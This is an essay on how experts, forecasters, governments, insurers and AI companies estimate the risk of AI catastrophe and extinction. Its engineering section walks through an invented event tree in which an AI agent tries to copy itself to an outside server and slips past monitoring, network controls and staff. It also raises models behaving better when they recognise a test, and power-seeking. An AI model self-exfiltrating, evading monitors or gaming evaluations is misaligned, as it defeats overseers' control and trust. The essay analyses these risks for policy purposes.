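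According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Even the lower figure, about 1 in 260, is far above the 1 in 10,000 that Buffon thought people could ignore. The puzzles about fanaticism concern much smaller probabilities, so they do not give a reason to dismiss the risk.

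Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side much, which would be strange if everyone had been weighing the evidence carefully. They think it more likely that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. That is some reason to distrust the highest estimates. But the superforecasters didn't move much either, and we can't tell who is right from an explanation of why people fail to agree.

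In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

### Accuracy about progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

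The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so the results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December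 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

This undermines confidence that AI is safe if that confidence rests on progress being slow. But a forecast of extinction combines the chance that AI becomes powerful enough with the chance that powerful AI then kills everyone, and Todd's comparison tests only the first. In Ord's calculation, raising the chance of sufficiently powerful AI from 50% to 100% would double the total from 10% to 20%. The same correction would lift the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% only if they had given such AI less than a 13% chance of arriving by 2100. Otherwise, part of the gap has to come from what they expect powerful AI to do. Faster progress could also make a disaster more likely by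 leaving less time for safety work, but benchmark scores do not test this. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on output or employment by now, even though they had underestimated the technology.

### Later and higher estimates

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of people who work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and all were between 5% and 95%.

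These numbers are much higher than the tournament's, partly because the question was broader. The question covered every cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. It also included disempowerment, which people might survive. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction over the following 300 years. On that guess, a 20% chance of takeover would mean a 5% chance of extinction from takeover.

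The sample matters at least as much. Few people spend their careers on a risk they consider negligible, and the organizers chose whom to invite. Other AI safety researchers pointed out when the results appeared that the survey does not cover the full range of opinion inside the field. A broader 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences had produced lower figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

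*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers nearer and smaller catastrophes. It reports a Delphi study, run between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw the group's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Each of the 272 participants rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organizations and governments took no new measures. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest chance, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10%.

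For this panel, however, a catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, about 0.0125% of the world's population, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Participants could also count harms such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, and forecasters gave it a chance of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The two sets of figures can therefore both be right. Adding up the 18 risks would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could fall under several categories. Saeri and his co-authors also acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Even so, a 10% chance of a million deaths within five years would be intolerable under many existing safety frameworks, whatever the chance of extinction.

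| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Delphi panel | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |
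| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% (median), 34.1% (mean) |

Individual warnings have also become starker. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher gave that probability for the next ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These reports show that serious worry is common among people close to the technology. They do not establish how likely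 a catastrophe is, since someone could sensibly want a slowdown at a 1% risk of extinction as well as at 30%.

The table also mixes medians and means, which can differ a lot when a few people are very worried. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. The median would be the same if the tenth expert had said 99%. The mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right, so the one worried expert accounts for most of it. A third method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 1.6%. No method is correct in general, because the right choice depends on whether the lone expert knows something the others do not.

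The problem is severe in the tournament data, where the middle 90% of forecasts of AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who said exactly zero. A minority's high forecasts barely affect the median of such data but largely determine the mean. Comparing the Delphi panel's means with the tournament's medians therefore mixes different kinds of average as well as different events.

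### Exaggerated or merely unreliable

In the essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the arguments behind estimates like Ord's and finds them weaker than they first appear. He also sees concern shifting from threats that scientists can study in detail, such as asteroids and climate change, to threats that are hard to study at all. Ord's estimate for AI, which is a hundred times his estimate for climate change, fits that pattern.

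One of Thorstad's targets is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Carlsmith gave 65% to sufficiently capable AI becoming feasible by 2070 and 80% to there being strong incentives to build it. He gave 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, 65% to some of the dangerous ones seeking power in highly damaging ways, 40% to this ending in the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith says too little to support the central idea that AI systems would seek power on this scale. Even if power is useful for almost any goal, it does not follow that an AI system would try to take it from all of humanity.

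The objection applies to the steps that matter most. If the three steps about safety, power-seeking and disempowerment have probabilities of 60%, 80% and 60%, the total is 14%. If they have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 20%, it is 0.8%. Nothing in the report rules out either set. However, a weak argument for 40% gives no reason to believe 1%. To bring the total down to 0.1% with the other steps unchanged, all three would have to be about 13%, and a sceptic needs reasons for that too. Thorstad can reply that extinction is so extraordinary that it should start with a very low probability. This is reasonable for familiar hazards, which humanity has survived for a very long time, but less convincing for machines that can outthink people, because humanity has no record of surviving those.

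In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of AI extinction well enough for governments to rely on it. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past records, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither similar past events nor an accepted theory to work from, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions is weak evidence of skill with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance is 0.1%. Most likely, none of them will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if the forecaster were right, so the tenfold error would go unnoticed.

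Better forecasters may not solve this, because questions about extinction are far from ordinary. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of risk estimates that reasonable people can reject, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. The criticism of the estimates is largely right, but it gives no reason to assume that the risk is low. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were low. Baum shares the doubts and suggests that there may be no real experts on the probability of an AI takeover, but he thinks it is high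 enough to plan for. He prefers measures that work reasonably well across many possible futures, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The probability matters most when a measure is expensive. Suppose a restriction on AI costs the world $10 trillion and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 10%, the restriction saves 80 million lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves about 3 million, at $3.3 million each, a price that American regulators accept for ordinary safety rules but most countries could not afford. At 0.01%, the cost is $125 million per life, and only someone who gives great weight to future generations, or to avoiding extinction as such, would pay it. All three results assume that the restriction cuts the risk by a tenth, which is as much a guess as any of the probabilities.

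## Worst cases in official and AI risk assessments, and what they may displace

UK officials plan for a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variants. It is much worse than the central estimate but less severe than the most extreme possibilities.

Each risk belongs to a government department, which first picks a scenario. Internal guidance from 2019, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), required the scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and generally to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability was enough. Officials excluded risks that resembled a more likely one and risks they had too little evidence to assess. Under deep uncertainty, the second exclusion can remove the risks that most need study.

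According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the department then estimates the chance that the scenario itself, rather than a milder version, will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for attacks. It places this likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. It also scores impact from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of harm that include deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. Officials plot the two scores on a grid. Under the 2019 guidance, risks that scored high on both were likely to need their own plans, while general preparations for common consequences, such as mass casualties or power cuts, covered many of the others.

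The top band for deaths starts just above 1,000, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths as a pandemic that kills 800,000. Human extinction would get that score too. These bands are good enough for deciding which risks need their own plan, but they hide the differences in size that matter most when the distribution of harm has a fat tail.

The UK government published its latest National Risk Register in July 2026. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), the government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does damage, and assesses such risks by a separate method. The register also covers AI as something that makes other risks worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next edition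 would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios.

The label "chronic" fits only some of these scenarios. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes a gradual loss of control from a sudden one, and a sudden one would be an emergency like any other in the register. An earlier UK government paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI but noted that many experts thought it highly unlikely. Such a threat could still qualify as a reasonable worst case. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times the 2019 threshold, though they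 may expect most of that risk to come later.

### The influenza plan

Covid-19 showed what can go wrong with this method. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, begins its criticism of the country's risk assessments by saying that they relied too much on one scenario, pandemic influenza. The 2019 assessment estimated 820,000 deaths in that scenario. The only other scenario for a human infectious disease was a small outbreak based on SARS, with 200 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

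The planners had therefore imagined a disaster much deadlier than Covid-19, but of a different kind. Their influenza scenario left out countermeasures, because nobody could predict how well these would work, and officials came to treat the deaths as unavoidable. They planned to cope with a pandemic and gave little thought to stopping one. In the SARS scenario, basic contact tracing contained the outbreak, so nobody prepared to trace contacts on the scale of a pandemic. Nobody had assessed the risks of a lockdown either, and the lockdown that followed was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

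A worst case is also easy to misread. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that there was a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives an expected 22,500 deaths a year, which is far too high because the 3% covered pandemics of any severity. It came from the three pandemics of the twentieth century, and even the worst of them, in 1918, killed about 228,000 people in Britain.

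Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry accepted that influenza had been, and still was, the greatest pandemic risk, but concluded that another coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable. It recommended a wider range of scenarios, more attention to prevention and less weight on likelihood. Putting less weight on likelihood is good advice for preparations that help in many disasters, such as the capacity to test people for a new disease. It is less useful when a disaster needs expensive preparations of its own, because ranking by severity alone would put every imaginable extinction scenario at the top.

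The UK government (2025) has since brought in outside experts to challenge the assessments and started a pilot assessing how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. Pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). But officials are still reviewing the wider use of multiple scenarios and do not expect to change the method until 2027. For AI, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is closer to what the Inquiry wanted, with five scenarios ranging from slower progress than expected to rapid growth with severe risks.

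### The American assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess existential risks and report every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately, and must cover even very unlikely threats. For individual threats, the law requires estimates only where they are feasible and credible. The agencies must also write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe and test it in an exercise.

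The department gave the assessment to RAND, a research organisation. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues looked at AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They wrote that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, destabilise governments and economies, and perhaps disempower humanity.

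RAND gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. It had no past cases or accepted theory to work from, so leaving the number out was more honest than inventing one. But Congress wanted estimates partly to compare threats, and it still cannot tell from RAND's work whether AI deserves more money than pandemics.

In 2025, another RAND team worked outside the Act to examine whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon found that this would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They could not rule it out, however, and did not estimate its probability. The Act does not require another official report until the 2030s, which is too long to wait given how much AI has changed since 2024.

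### Methods from nuclear power, aviation and insurance

Engineers have long estimated the risk of accidents that have never happened, and some AI researchers want to borrow their methods. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first fault and works forwards, branching at each step on whether the next safeguard holds. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the two and adds probabilities, many of them from records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail.

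Here is an event tree with invented numbers. An AI agent has a 10% chance each year of trying to copy itself to an outside server. Monitoring software misses 10% of such attempts. Network controls fail to block 10% of the missed attempts, and staff fail to delete 20% of the resulting copies before they do serious harm. The chance of serious harm is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year.

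This assumes that an agent that has fooled the monitor is no more likely than any other to get past the remaining safeguards, but such an agent may well understand those too. Suppose that, once the monitor has failed, the network controls fail half the time and the staff fail 80% of the time.

| Outcome in a given year (invented numbers) | Safeguards fail independently | Safeguards tend to fail together |
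|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Monitor catches the attempt | 9% | 9% |
| Network controls block it | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Staff delete the copy in time | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Serious harm | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Serious harm is now 20 times as likely, even though the monitor is as good as before. Engineers know this problem well. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power supply, and the tsunami it caused then flooded most of the backup generators. Unlike a tsunami, a capable AI agent might look for the weakest safeguard.

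Fault trees have a more basic problem with AI, because the billions of numbers inside a language model do not have failure rates of their own, as the separately testable parts of a pump do. Both kinds of tree also leave out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of, so the total can look complete when it is not.

Systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, deals better with accidents in which no single part breaks. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. They then ask how an instruction could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon. For example, staff might shut down an AI agent too late because its progress report looked normal. Chin recommends the method for risks that arise from feedback and interactions. But it gives no probabilities, and analysts still have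 to guess what an unfamiliar AI system might do.

Regulators often judge the results against a limit on tolerable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that a member of the public should have to accept from an industrial hazard, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. Since extinction kills everyone, its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. The superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 would therefore fall between the two thresholds. The tournament experts' median of 3% by 2100 is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which would exceed the tolerable limit.

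These limits are useful only if someone can measure the risk. By a standard statistical rule, an AI system must complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure before testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. This works only if the tests resemble real use and the system does not behave better when it recognises a test. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that companies use tolerable-risk limits to help decide which AI capabilities should trigger safeguards. They would then base most decisions on the capabilities, which are easier to test. This is practical, but someone still has to judge how much risk each capability brings.

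Insurers also have to price disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed AI catastrophe scenarios and that independent underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly. The proposal is modelled on American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

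Carpenter and his co-authors divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past losses assumes zero loss from the last two groups. Once someone writes a scenario down, underwriters can include it. To use invented figures, a scenario with a 0.1% yearly chance and a cost of $500 billion would add $500 million a year to the expected loss. It matters to keep imagined catastrophes separate from past ones because someone who has spent weeks making a story vivid may start to find it likely, even though every added detail makes that exact story less probable.

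The proposal is sensible, but the Atlanta exercise supports only half of it, because the government specified the attack and asked the insurers what it would cost them, not how likely it was. For AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the cost, and underwriters have no better past data to work from than the people who write the scenarios do.

### Anthropic's risk report

AI companies mostly make a written argument that the risk is acceptable. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act on goals their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

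METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but it attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

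These findings are consistent, because the best guess is a central estimate and the criticism concerns how much worse the truth could be. In terms of the event tree, METR thinks a dangerous attempt is unlikely to get far with today's models, but it has little confidence in the safeguards that would have to stop an attempt by a more capable model. The reassurance will therefore weaken as models improve, unless the safeguards and the evidence for them improve too.

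METR had made a similar complaint about another part of Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR treats missing evidence as a reason to worry, whereas the 2019 British guidance treated it as a reason to leave a risk out. METR's approach is better for a technology that changes this fast.

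### Whether extinction draws attention from present harms

Some critics of the AI industry think that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because of the risk of losing control of civilization. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, argued in a reply that the letter ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds also makes the technology look more impressive than it is and hides the responsibility of the companies that build it. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency,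 accountability and working conditions.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile Torres also argued on engineering grounds that researchers should build systems with defined tasks, because engineers can test those, while nobody can say what it would mean to test a system that is supposed to do everything. People who worry about extinction could accept this argument, since it is close to the reason fault trees work badly for AI.

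The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms resembles the climate critics' fear that extreme scenarios crowd out likelier ones, but it has been tested experimentally. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasized its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

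This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that the public has a fixed amount of worry and uses it up on extinction. It is weak evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, since participants saw a few headlines and answered straight away. It also cannot show what happens to funding or lawmaking, because grant money and parliamentary time are limited even if people can worry about two things at once. To test the critics' main claim, researchers would have to follow budgets, staff and bills, and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

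There are individual cases on both sides. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The critics had warned of such a shift, although the government presented it as a matter of national security, not a response to fears of extinction. But the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers finished when talk of extinction was at its height, regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing as well as the most powerful models.

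The influenza plan is a better-documented case of displacement, because the Inquiry could trace it through years of official papers. Planning for one worst case displaced planning for other possible pandemics. Officials could have reduced the problem by adding a scenario for a new coronavirus and planning for large-scale contact tracing, without paying less attention to influenza.
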